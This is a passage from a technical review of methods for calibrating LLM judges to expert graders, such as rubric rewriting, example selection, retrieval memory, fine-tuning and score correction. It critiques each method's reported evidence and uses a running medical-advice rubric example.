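Even with guessed reasons, GradeOpt worked well on the original data. Averaged over eight questions, GPT-4o matched the human score 67% of the time (kappa 0.43) with the experts' rubric alone and 83% of the time (kappa 0.68) with GradeOpt's rules. Han and Kim found no such gain when a model rewrote rubrics without access to human grades, which GradeOpt uses.

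The rules transferred less well to answers from a new, national sample of teachers. On one question, accuracy fell from 92% on the original test answers to 70% on the new ones, only slightly above the original rubric's 67% on the new answers. A further revision using 100 newly scored answers raised accuracy to 78%. On a second question, accuracy fell less, from 91% to 82%.

### From a wrong grade to a question

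GradeHITL also starts by grading answers that already have human scores. To find the most instructive ones, both systems use misconfidence, a measure that Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, proposed for choosing which examples to put in a prompt. It divides the probability that the model gives to its favourite wrong grade by the probability that it gives to the right one:

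ψ = max p(wrong grade | answer) / p(right grade | answer)

Suppose a physician has failed the reply "see a doctor if it gets worse" on the criterion "tells the user when to seek medical care". If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a pass and 0.2 to a fail, its misconfidence is the wrong grade's probability divided by the right grade's, or 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If it assigns 0.3 to a pass and 0.7 to a fail for another failed reply, its misconfidence is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A value above 1 means that the judge assigns a higher probability to the wrong grade than to the right one, and the highest values mark its most confident mistakes.

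The papers on GradeOpt and GradeHITL write this formula with the logarithms of the probabilities, which reverses the ranking. The confident mistake then scores 0.14 and the correct grade 3.38, so picking the highest values would select answers the judge already grades well. This may only be a notation error, but Xu and Zhang's version of the formula is safer to reuse.

The model then writes questions about the rubric. For the stomach-ache reply, a useful question would be, "Does a condition such as 'if it gets worse' tell the user when to seek care, or must the reply give a time or a specific symptom?" This is better than asking how to grade the reply, because the answer will also apply to other replies.

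An expert can't answer every question, so the system ranks questions by the model's own confidence and sends the expert those with the lowest. It uses misconfidence to select answers to learn from, not to rank questions. Ranking by confidence saves the expert's time, but it may hide the worst misreadings. If a judge is mistakenly confident that any one condition is enough, the question may never reach the physician.

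Suppose the judge asks, and the physician replies, "A condition is enough if the user can recognise it, such as a temperature above 39°C. 'If it gets worse' is too vague." This answer settles what "when" means and partly clarifies the threshold.

The system then tests the question and answer on validation data, a set of graded replies that it uses to check revisions. It keeps the pair if the judge now agrees with the physicians more often, for example on 16 of 20 replies instead of 14, and otherwise drops it.

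This filter removes irrelevant questions and careless answers, but it can also remove good ones. If no validation reply contains a vague condition, the physician's ruling changes no grades and the system discards it. The system also discards the ruling if the people who graded the validation data interpreted the criterion differently from the physician. A developer should want to know about that disagreement, so the discarded question-answer pairs are worth reading.

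Pairs that help separately may still repeat or contradict one another. A selector therefore chooses which of the remaining pairs to use, and learns to do this by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. It receives a reward R after each attempt:

R = +1 if the revised rules grade better than the previous ones

R = −1 otherwise

The reward does not depend on the size of the change, so rules that correct one answer get the same reward as rules that correct ten. Chance can therefore easily affect the reward when there are few answers to check.

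Finally, the reflector uses the chosen pairs to analyse the errors. Its diagnosis might be that the judge accepted any condition, while the physician wants one the user can recognise. The refiner then adds a rule: "Fail a reply whose only condition is that symptoms get worse. Pass a reply that names a sign the user can check." As in GradeOpt, the original criterion is unchanged.

### What the expert's answers added

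Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL on 1,376 answers to six questions about mathematics teaching. GPT-4o was the model, one grading expert answered its questions, and the researchers ran the system three times. They also tried a version that chose question-and-answer pairs at random instead of using the trained selector. The table gives the average over the six questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
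|---|---|---|---|
| GradeOpt, no expert | 0.795 | 0.603 | 0.740 |
| GradeHITL, random pairs | 0.795 | 0.625 | 0.717 |
| GradeHITL, trained selector | 0.820 | 0.670 | 0.765 |

The full system does better than GradeOpt on all three measures, but random pairs do not improve accuracy. They produce about a third of the gain in kappa and lower weighted kappa, which counts large errors more heavily. Most of the improvement therefore depends on choosing the right pairs, and the selector needs human scores to learn how to choose them.

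The improvement is also small for a test of this size. Each question had about 46 test answers, so one answer changes the score by about 2 percentage points. All six questions together had about 275, so a gain of 2.5 points is roughly seven more correct grades. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many answers only one of the two systems graded correctly. Suppose there were 25 such answers, 16 graded correctly by GradeHITL and 9 by GradeOpt. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. If there were only seven, all graded correctly by GradeHITL, the figure would be 1.6%. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of the model's randomness, but it doesn't enlarge the test unless each run uses new answers.

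The gain also varied by question, and on question 3 weighted kappa fell. Another of the six appears to be a question from the GradeOpt study on which 180 of 231 answers have the same score. A judge that gave every answer that score would be right 78% of the time but have a kappa of 0. GradeOpt was right only 70% of the time on this question but had a kappa of 0.36, so accuracy alone is a poor guide here.

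Five of GradeOpt's six rows of results are identical to those in Chu and colleagues' paper, which suggests that Li and colleagues reused the earlier figures instead of running GradeOpt again. If so, the two systems may have learned from or graded different answers. The comparison could also understate GradeHITL's performance, because its outer loop ran only once, while GradeOpt's could run up to five times.

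The human expert's contribution to the gain is unclear because a language model answered the questions that the expert did not, and the rules draw on both sets of answers. A fairer test of that contribution would keep the selector and have the model answer every question. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a current model might need less help with the rubric or ask better questions.

For comparison, GradeOpt's automatic rules raised accuracy by 16 points over the original rubric, on a slightly different set of questions. Someone who already has a few hundred graded answers would do well to start with GradeOpt and reserve the expert for the remaining errors.

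### Which questions to ask

GradeHITL's questions arise from individual errors, but a single answer about how strict to be can affect a whole exam. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations grade about 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. A strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. A lenient prompt, which they added after preliminary grading was too harsh, gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording.

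The lenient reading brought all six configurations closer to the human scores. The average error per question fell from 2.29 to 1.87 points for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, and the average error in the total score fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended. The models might have improved as much by first asking the instructor, "Does a correct idea earn credit if its justification is incomplete?"

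Such a general answer still needs checking against actual work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended switched to the lenient reading, the correlation between its total scores and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Its scores were closer to the human scores on average, but it was worse at telling stronger students from weaker ones. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because there were so few students.

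The judge also needs to ask the expert how to resolve conflicts between criteria. Pan and colleagues warn that a judge can trade safety against concision without recording the choice. If the stomach-ache rubric also sets a word limit, the judge could ask, "If a reply needs more than 40 words to name the warning signs, which criterion takes priority?" The developer can then store the answer with the rubric, where others can see it and object.

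The expert should also be free to reject the question. "Does a condition count, or must there be a time?" presupposes that the criterion is sound and only needs interpreting. A physician might think the criterion itself is wrong, because a mild stomach ache usually needs no doctor and the reply should explain home care first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that researchers refine their categories and concepts by working through borderline cases, and that a model which forces a label on each case deprives them of that work. A question with only two permitted answers could likewise keep an expert from refining the criterion.

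*APTER* (2026), a method for training language models with rubrics based on expert criteria, gives experts more room. They examine cases in which they and the judge disagree, and decide which of four things went wrong:

- The response really did fail.
- The judge made a wrong decision.
- The rubric written for that particular request was flawed.
- The source criteria behind the rubric were defective.

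Each diagnosis leads to a different repair. The experts can correct the examples that teach the judge, change a rubric or its weights, or propose adding, removing or revising a source criterion. A system that doesn't distinguish between these diagnoses may keep adding rules to a criterion that needs replacing. GradeHITL is vulnerable to this problem because its refiner can't change the original text.

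*APTER* allows changes to the source criteria only between training runs. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) instead has a model revise a baseline rubric by comparing it with the experts' criticisms. The model keeps each criterion or strengthens its wording, and adds new criteria only where the criticisms reveal a gap. The baseline comes from a product's requirements and doesn't yet reflect the experts' views, so there is less reason to protect its wording than if experts had written it.

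### One round and several

GradeHITL's outer loop ran once, so the expert answered one round of questions. With more rounds, the system could ask follow-up questions, try a proposed rule on new cases with the expert, and have the expert confirm the final wording.

In the stomach-ache example, the physician said that a condition is enough if the user can recognise it. The judge could follow up by asking whether "if the pain becomes severe" qualifies. The physician might say that it does for an adult, but not for a parent watching a baby. The first question would not have revealed that limit, because it didn't include the patient's age.

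The system could then look for replies that the old and new versions of the rubric grade differently, since these show what the new rule does. Under the rule drafted earlier, a reply passes if it "names a sign the user can check". Suppose a judge that follows this rule literally now fails "see a doctor today" because it names no sign. The physician would immediately see that this is wrong, and the refiner could change the rule to "names a time or a sign the user can check". Validation data can reveal the same mistake, but only if they include such a reply. Someone who knows the criterion's purpose may notice the mistake just by reading the rule.

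Several existing systems do parts of this. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, which tests whether a model can ask useful questions over several turns. The tested model receives a modified request that may lack information the model needs. A second model has the original request and decides whether each reply is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the second model responds as the user and reveals more of the missing information. The tested model must answer on the last turn.

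AskBench is for assistants that question users, but a developer could adapt it for judges. A second model would play the expert, using a physician's notes on how to read a criterion, and the judge would have to ask it for what it needs. This would be a cheap way to discard judges that ask about the wrong point. It would be less useful for predicting how a judge would do in real consultations, because the simulated expert has an answer ready, while a physician may never have thought about the case.

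Xie and colleagues return to people several times, although they collect scores and don't ask questions. In each round, people score a small sample of student answers and give their reasons, and a model uses these to rewrite the rubric. The next round uses a new sample, which can expose faults in the last rewrite. The researchers compared random samples with samples that matched the spread of scores across the whole class, as the model had graded it. The table shows the average error in points on the first two questions of their operating systems dataset:

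| Rubric | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant's detailed rubric | 4.51 | 5.90 |
| Rewritten from random samples | 4.42 | 5.95 |
| Rewritten from matched samples | 4.05 | 5.70 |

Random samples made little difference on either question, and most of the improvement came with the matched ones. The gain in GradeHITL also depended mainly on selection. In both systems, what the researchers chose to use seems to matter more than simply consulting someone.

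Experts can also respond to the judge's grades directly. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, describes sessions in which experts saw the chatbot's outputs next to an AI judge's ratings. The team first explained that an automated judge would apply the criteria, so that the experts would not treat the task as ordinary human grading. The experts disagreed with some of the ratings, and the criteria became more descriptive during the review.

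Later the developers combined expert input with automated scores and their own judgement, reasoning that the sessions had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. Similarly, in GradeHITL a model answers the questions that the expert did not answer. Both the developers and the model are predicting the expert's view, and a second round would let the expert correct their predictions.

Sapkota and Murshed propose a workflow for confirming a revision, in which the instructor can approve, revise or reject the judge's output, or recalibrate the judge. They tested the models' grades but not this workflow. In *iRULER* (2026), users refine a rubric with a model's help and decide what goes into it. The judge's total scores for writing agreed more closely with those of two experienced writing tutors when it used a rubric (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88) than when it didn't (0.76). This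 is good evidence for using a rubric, but it doesn't show how much the repeated refinement contributed.

None of these results isolates the value of a second conversation with the same expert. To measure it, a study would have to keep the expert's total time fixed, because otherwise any gain might come from extra answers rather than from the follow-up. One expert could answer twelve questions in a single sitting, and another could answer four in each of three sittings, with later questions depending on earlier answers. The judges calibrated on each set of answers would then grade the same held-out cases.

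Some systems regularly get input from experts without questioning them. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) sends the grades it is least confident in to a person, then trains on the corrections. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers criteria from the comments that experts write on a text. As it refined its rubrics, they covered more of the reference criteria in five of six domains, and agreement improved in four. Both methods use work that experts may already be doing, so they take less of the experts' time than a consultation. But when a correction comes without a reason, the system has to infer how the expert interprets the criterion, as it does with a preference between two replies.

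## Changing the judge from an expert's corrections

Suppose a physician fails the reply "see a doctor if it gets worse" and explains that the condition for seeing a doctor must be one the user can recognise. The correction settles that grade, but it affects later grades only if the developer changes the judge's instructions, its examples, the model itself or the scores it outputs.

| Route | What the expert supplies | What changes | How it can fail |
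|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rubric | Grades with reasons | The criteria, or the rules added to them | Rules contradict each other or fit only the cases they came from |
| Add graded examples | A few graded cases | A fixed set of examples in every prompt | The examples show nothing the judge gets wrong |
| Retrieve similar cases | A growing store of graded cases | The examples, chosen afresh for each piece of work | The closest stored case is a poor guide |
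| Retrain the model | Many graded cases | The model's internal weights | The training fits the sample too closely and is lost when the model changes |
| Correct the scores | Scores for cases the judge has also scored | The judge's scores, after grading | The correction fits only one judge model |

### Rewriting the rubric

GradeHITL writes new rules after asking an expert questions, but a system can also derive rules from an expert's existing grades and comments. At Microsoft, AI judges check security rules written by a model before customers receive them. Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues (2026) describe in *TAG* how they calibrate these judges. An expert marks each item as valid or not valid on each criterion and writes a reason. They use 60% of the graded items to revise the judge's prompt, 20% to choose between versions and 20% for a final test.

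The judge grades a small batch three times and takes the majority verdict. A stronger model receives the items where the judge and the expert disagree, along with the expert's reasons, and rewrites the criteria. After several rounds, the developers choose a version that is accurate on the second set and rarely passes bad work. They prefer a strict judge because a bad item that passes reaches every customer, while a good one that fails can be retried. The paper gives no agreement figure for the final test, so it describes a sensible procedure but doesn't show how well it works.

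Prompt optimizers automate this kind of revision by trying many versions of a prompt and keeping those that score best on graded cases. GradeOpt is designed for grading student answers, and GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA are general-purpose. The gains can be small. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), GEPA changed six small judges' agreement with people by at most 0.06 on two datasets, one about hate speech and one about who is in the wrong in everyday conflicts.

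Corrections often call for different changes to the judge. Suppose the physician complains that the judge passed one reply with a vague condition and failed another that said "see a doctor today". An optimizer that handles both complaints together may write "consider whether the advice is specific enough", which helps with neither. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, call this rule dilution. Their system, CARO, sorts a judge's errors by type and writes a separate rule for each. In one example, 25 of the judge's 42 errors were giving one point to answers worth zero, so CARO addresses that type first.

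Even a well-aimed rule can cause new errors. For example, a rule that stops the judge from giving a point to worthless answers may also deny the point to some answers that deserve it. CARO therefore shows the rule-writing model all the error types at once and asks it to check for side effects. Chu and colleagues report that CARO grades better than earlier optimizers, including GradeOpt, which many of the same researchers built.

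Rules for different criteria can also interfere with each other. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) calibrated a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on the four qualities in SummEval. They used TextGrad, an optimizer in which one model criticises the judge's scores and others turn the criticism into new instructions. Optimizing each quality separately raised the average correlation with experts on held-out summaries from 0.274 to 0.305.

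They then combined the best instruction for each quality into a single prompt, and the correlation fell to 0.220, below the 0.284 reached with a plain "Rate from 1 to 5" prompt. They had chosen the instructions by their results on the test summaries, which should have favoured the combined prompt. For consistency (whether a summary is true to the article), the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.105. In 6 of the 10 set-ups, the optimizer never improved on the plain prompt. Stronger judges gained more, but optimizing one quality at a time still worked best. This supports Microsoft's choice to give each criterion its own prompt.

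Rewritten rules can also overfit, matching the cases used to write them but doing worse on others. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers graded 540 texts and used them to tune the prompt for a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the researchers was 0.555 on those texts but 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. A second judge, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 on both sets. The researchers had worked from DeepSeek's errors, so the prompt may have fitted that model's mistakes, though with only 108 held-out texts, chance could also have contributed to the drop.

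Checking each revision to the judge on separate cases limits how much worse the judge gets. Without this check, the score for one of Darshan and Divekar's set-ups fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven rounds. When they accepted only revisions that did not increase the error on separate cases, the scores stayed roughly level.

A more detailed rubric can help with some criteria but not others. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to medical questions, found that detailed instructions could bring a judge closer to experts on correctness, but broader instructions worked better for relevance.

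### Adding graded examples

An expert who finds it hard to put a rule into words can supply graded cases instead. The developer puts a few of them in the judge's prompt and uses the same ones every time.

Examples have had mixed results. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), they raised a measure of agreement with human graders from 0.80 to 0.86. The test was small, and on one quality, completeness, disagreements fell only from seven to five. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), judges reviewed AI-written feedback for students, and their average kappa with human reviewers was almost the same with examples (0.603) as without (0.604).

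How much examples help seems to depend on the model. *AltRA-Test* found that examples changed five Gemini and GPT judges' agreement with people by no more than 0.04 on the hate-speech and everyday-conflict datasets. All six small judges improved by between 0.08 and 0.16 on hate speech, but one of them, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 0.24 to 0.13 on everyday conflicts. A capable model probably grades typical cases correctly already, so typical examples teach it little.

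In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore look for pairs of answers with similar wording but different grades. For the medical-care criterion, one such pair would be "see a doctor if it gets worse", which fails, and "see a doctor if your temperature passes 39°C", which passes. Together, the two answers show where the physician separates a pass from a fail.

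GUIDE searches for the set of examples that helps the judge grade a validation set most accurately. It tries adding or swapping in a similar example with a neighbouring grade, and when two sets are equally accurate, it chooses the one with more contrasting pairs. A model also writes an explanation of why each answer deserves its grade and not the one above or below.

The researchers report better grading than with examples chosen only for similarity, especially on borderline answers. But unless an expert explains the grades, the model has to infer the reasons from the grades themselves, as in GradeOpt.

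### Retrieving similar past cases

A prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. With retrieval, the developer keeps every graded case in a store, and the system picks a few to put in the prompt for each new piece of work. The expert can keep adding cases without making the prompt longer.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used this method to score the tone of 90,000 chatbot replies. Five people rated 36 replies on 7-point scales and gave reasons. For each new reply, the judge's prompt included three of the 36, matched by subject, the persona the chatbot had adopted and how far the conversation had progressed. It also included all five people's ratings and reasons, to show where they disagreed.

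On held-out replies, the judge's scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the average human rating on four qualities, including harm and empathic language. The correlation was 0.54 for how human the chatbot seemed, and the raters also agreed less with each other on that quality. Reani and colleagues did not run the same judge without the stored cases, so the study doesn't show how much those cases contributed.

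Retrieved cases can also mislead the judge. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) gave a judge examples of graded essays similar to the one it had to mark. Very good or very bad examples pulled its grades towards theirs, especially when they came last. Three fixed essays, one excellent, one average and one failed, gave steadier results because the judge saw the same range every time.

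### How MemAlign works

*MemAlign*, from the data and AI company Databricks, combines written rules with retrieved cases. It is available in MLflow, an open-source toolkit for developing AI systems. According to MLflow's user guide *Judge Alignment*, the developer needs at least ten cases that both the judge and a person have graded. The guide recommends that at least 30% be positive and at least 30% negative.

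With the stomach-ache reply, the process would run as follows:

1. The judge passes "see a doctor if it gets worse". The physician fails it and comments, "The user has to be able to recognise the condition."
2. A model turns the comment into a general guideline, such as "a condition counts only if the user can recognise it". Databricks calls the list of guidelines semantic memory.
3. The system stores the reply itself with the physician's feedback. This second store, episodic memory, mainly holds cases that the judge got wrong.
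4. A new reply arrives: "go to hospital if you feel really unwell". The system puts every guideline into the prompt and adds the stored cases most similar to the new one. In the company's main tests it added five.
5. The judge grades the new reply with all of this in view.

If the physician later decides that "really unwell" is clear enough, the developer can delete or overwrite the old record, and the system then updates its memory. Every guideline goes into every prompt, so an outdated one would affect all later grades.

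### How Databricks tested MemAlign

Databricks ran the tests itself, on five kinds of judgement, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, learned from up to 50 examples per dataset, and Databricks tested it on the rest. The company repeated each experiment three times and compared MemAlign with MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA.

On the examples it had learned from, MemAlign often agreed with the human grade more than 90% of the time, while the optimizers often levelled off between 70% and 90%. MemAlign has an advantage here because the most similar case in its store may be the example itself, with the expert's answer attached. Corrected mistakes therefore stay corrected, which is useful, but this is weak evidence of how well the judge will grade new work.

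On unseen examples, MemAlign was better than the optimizers at judging whether answers were correct and performed about as well as they did on the other four kinds of judgement. Databricks ran one of the optimizers, GEPA, on its "light" setting, so a longer search might have improved GEPA's results.

The difference in speed and cost is clearer. MemAlign took seconds to learn from fewer than 50 examples and cost 1 to 12 cents per update, while the optimizers took several minutes or more and cost 10 to 100 times as much. An expert can therefore comment on a grade and see the effect almost at once. However, searching for similar cases can add up to a second to each grade.

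Databricks also compared comments with bare grades. Comments had a slight advantage when the judge had five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only one criterion, how well a response interprets industry jargon. Still, it makes sense that a physician's sentence about recognisable conditions would replace several graded replies from which the judge would otherwise have to infer the rule.

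### The Genie Code follow-up

A second Databricks team applied MemAlign to Genie Code, the company's data science assistant, which writes complete machine-learning notebooks. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues had experts grade 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on nine criteria and justify each score. Nine AI judges, one per criterion, used the same rubrics. The average gap between judge and expert was 0.10 points or less on four criteria, but 0.68 on model training. The judges tended to be too generous.

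The team did use held-out cases. They divided the notebooks into four groups, calibrated each judge on three groups and tested it on the fourth, then rotated until every notebook had served as a test. Each judge therefore learned from about 38 notebooks, not 50. The table shows the average error for the four criteria with the largest gaps:

| Criterion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
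| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | −74% |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 | −78% |
| Data imputation (filling in missing values) | 0.474 | 0.053 | −89% |
| Data exploration | 0.407 | about 0.54 | about +32% |

The first three are large improvements, and because the team tested on held-out notebooks, they are better evidence than MemAlign's results on examples it had already been given. However, they still come from the developer and cover only one product and a small sample. Data imputation applies only to notebooks with missing data, and its figures are consistent with total error falling from 9 points to 1 across 19 notebooks, or from 18 to 2 across 38.

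The team's confidence intervals are also about 30% too narrow, because the team calculated them by repeatedly drawing samples of 100 notebooks from a set of 50. The usual method draws samples the same size as the original set.

Results on the data exploration criterion got worse, although the change could be chance. The experts also disagreed with each other most on this criterion, so MemAlign had no consistent standard to learn.

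Nosov and colleagues had expected the stored notebooks to cause trouble, because there were so few that the "most similar" one might not be similar. But when they repeated the test with only the guidelines, the judge did worse on most criteria. Data imputation no longer improved. On experiment logging, the judge had been close to the experts, with an error of 0.062, and guidelines alone raised the error to 0.396. General rules can therefore spoil grades that were already right, and concrete cases seem to keep the judge from applying the rules too broadly. The exception was data exploration, which may have improved without the stored cases, since these included notebooks the experts had disagreed on.

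### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it is more likely to give the grades the experts gave. The experts supply only grades, though usually many of them. In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, adding examples to the prompt made no difference, but a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 agreed with the human reviewers more closely than any judge that relied on prompts. CHiL(L)Grader also relies on retraining.

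Soft prompt tuning is a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It learns a short series of numbers that is placed before the ordinary prompt and works like an instruction, though people can't read it. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses this method to bring a judge's grades closer to those annotators gave.

With few graded cases, either method can overfit, just as a rewritten rubric can. Neither makes it easy to withdraw a single correction. If the physician changes her mind about "really unwell", the developer has to change the training data and train again. Switching to a better model also requires training again, because the new weights contain nothing of the old training. A developer can copy guidelines and stored cases into the new model's prompt, but should still test them, since the new model may apply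 the same guideline differently.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Suppose a judge and a physician score four replies from 1 to 5 for how well they tell the user when to seek care:

| Reply | Judge | Physician | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2.9 |

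The judge is too generous, by 1.5 points on average. A linear correction predicts the physician's score from the judge's:

corrected score = α × judge's score + β

The standard way to choose α and β is to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The judge's scores average 3.5 and the physician's average 2. For each reply, the judge's difference from 3.5 is multiplied by the physician's difference from 2, and these products add up to 3. The squares of the judge's differences add up to 5, so α is 3/5, or 0.6, and β is 2 − 0.6 × 3.5, or −0.1. A score of 4 from the judge becomes 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3. The average error falls from 1.5 points to 0.2, but this is measured on the same four replies used to calculate the correction.

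This correction repairs a judge that is too generous or uses too much of the scale, but not one that ranks replies wrongly. If the judge gives a 4 to both a good reply and a dangerous one, both become 2.3. The correction also applies only to the judge it was made for. If a new model gives reply D a 3, as the physician did, the old formula turns that correct score into 1.7.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, propose a linear correction of this kind, with a separate α and β for each measure of quality, but they did not fit or test it. Their argument for it is that human and judge scores are correlated across ten measures. They compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human graders on 242 customer-service conversations in retail and telecoms. The correlation in retail was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but in telecoms it was only 0.30 and 0.59.

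Even the retail figures are weaker support than they look, because they show only that measures with high human averages tend to have high judge averages. Correcting the judge on one measure requires that it score better conversations higher on that measure. Much of the correlation also comes from one measure, the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error, which averages about 2.5 in the human scores while every other measure averages below 1. Without it, the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76.

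The study also shows that a correction fitted to one judge can make another judge's scores worse. One measure was the share of an agent's requests for confirmation that were necessary. In one retail set-up, the human score was 0.478, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.97 and GPT-5's about 0.25. Matching the human score would mean roughly halving GPT-4.1's score but roughly doubling GPT-5's. A developer who switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and kept the old correction would turn 0.25 into 0.12, which is further from the human score. The human graders also disagreed in one telecoms set-up, where three people put the average number of recovery turns at 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0, so a correction fitted to one of them would be wrong for the others.

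### Learning how each annotator scores

A linear correction uses one score at a time. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), developed at Microsoft, uses the judge's answers to nine questions about the same conversation. One is how satisfied the user would be overall, and the others cover matters such as conciseness and citations. The judge gives a probability for each possible answer. If it gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 to scores of 1 to 4, its expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8.

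A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts the score that a particular annotator would give. Each of its weights, the numbers that determine how much an input counts, has two parts:

weight for an annotator = weight shared by everyone + that annotator's own adjustment

The shared part captures what annotators have in common. The adjustment lets the network learn that one annotator rarely gives a 4 and that another marks down long answers. Because the network draws on several answers, it can also reorder two conversations that the judge ranked wrongly.

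The network learned from 741 ratings that 24 annotators gave to simulated IT-support conversations. The test used 223 real conversations, which 13 of the same annotators had held with a chatbot and then rated from 1 to 4. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large misses extra weight:

| Method | Error | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
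| Judge's own overall score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Same score for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| Correction based on the overall question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric without personal adjustments | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The judge alone did worse than a constant guess, and correcting its overall score did only slightly better than one. Most of the improvement came from the extra questions and the personal adjustments. Removing the question about whether the chatbot gave citations lowered the correlation to 0.075, while removing the one about redundancy made almost no difference.

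The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, LLM-Rubric had an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401, while always guessing the same score gave an error of 0.82. If all three figures cover the same pooled scores, the lowest error possible with a correlation of 0.401 is 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²), or about 0.75, which is well above the reported 0.396. The error and correlation can both be right only if Hashemi and colleagues calculated them on different groupings of the scores, for example by taking correlations within each annotator's ratings. The modest correlation of 0.350 on real conversations is the more cautious guide.

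The judge was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and a current model might need less correction. The network would also have to be retrained for a new judge, since it was trained to map GPT-3.5's probabilities to people's scores. The network can't adjust to an individual annotator without some of their ratings, so a newly hired physician would have to grade a set of conversations first.

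## How consulting experts changes their criteria, and what to do when they disagree

The methods above treat an expert's grades as a fixed target for calibration, but her interpretation of a criterion can change while she grades, because she learns something from the cases or has seen the judge's assessments. Another expert may also have good reasons to grade the same work differently.

### How EvalGen works

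In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift". They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

The developer starts with a prompt, such as one for writing product descriptions. GPT-4 uses it to suggest criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check can be a short program, for criteria such as a word limit, or instructions for an AI judge, for qualities such as tone.

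While GPT-4 writes the candidates and EvalGen runs them, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the candidate for each criterion that best fits those marks. It uses two figures: coverage (C), the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate (F), the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. The two combine into one score:

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

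On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. Its alignment, the harmonic mean of the share of bad descriptions caught (0.73) and the share of good ones passed (0.61), was 0.66. SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human input, used nine checks and reached 0.54. On summaries of 84 medical conversations, both systems reached 0.48, though EvalGen used fewer checks. Human input therefore improved alignment in one of the two tests, and the researchers themselves provided that input in both.

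EvalGen collects one mark for each output, not one for each criterion. It assumes a good output passes every criterion, but a bad mark doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Four of the nine people who later tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately.

### Why people form criteria by grading

Those nine people were developers and other practitioners who had built products with language models. Most worked on a prompt for getting a model to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet and describe each one. They had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks and thought aloud as they worked.

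Five of the participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another had a rule against hashtags, then noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The rule did not cover that case, so the participant had to decide what the rule was for.

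Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22 because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. A written criterion covers the cases its author imagined. For example, "Tells the user when to seek medical care" looks complete until a chatbot replies "see a doctor if it gets worse", and the physician has to decide for the first time whether "if it gets worse" counts as saying when.

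Several participants realised that they needed to go back and change earlier grades. But one participant gave a bad grade twice only to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they no longer held the view those grades were based on.

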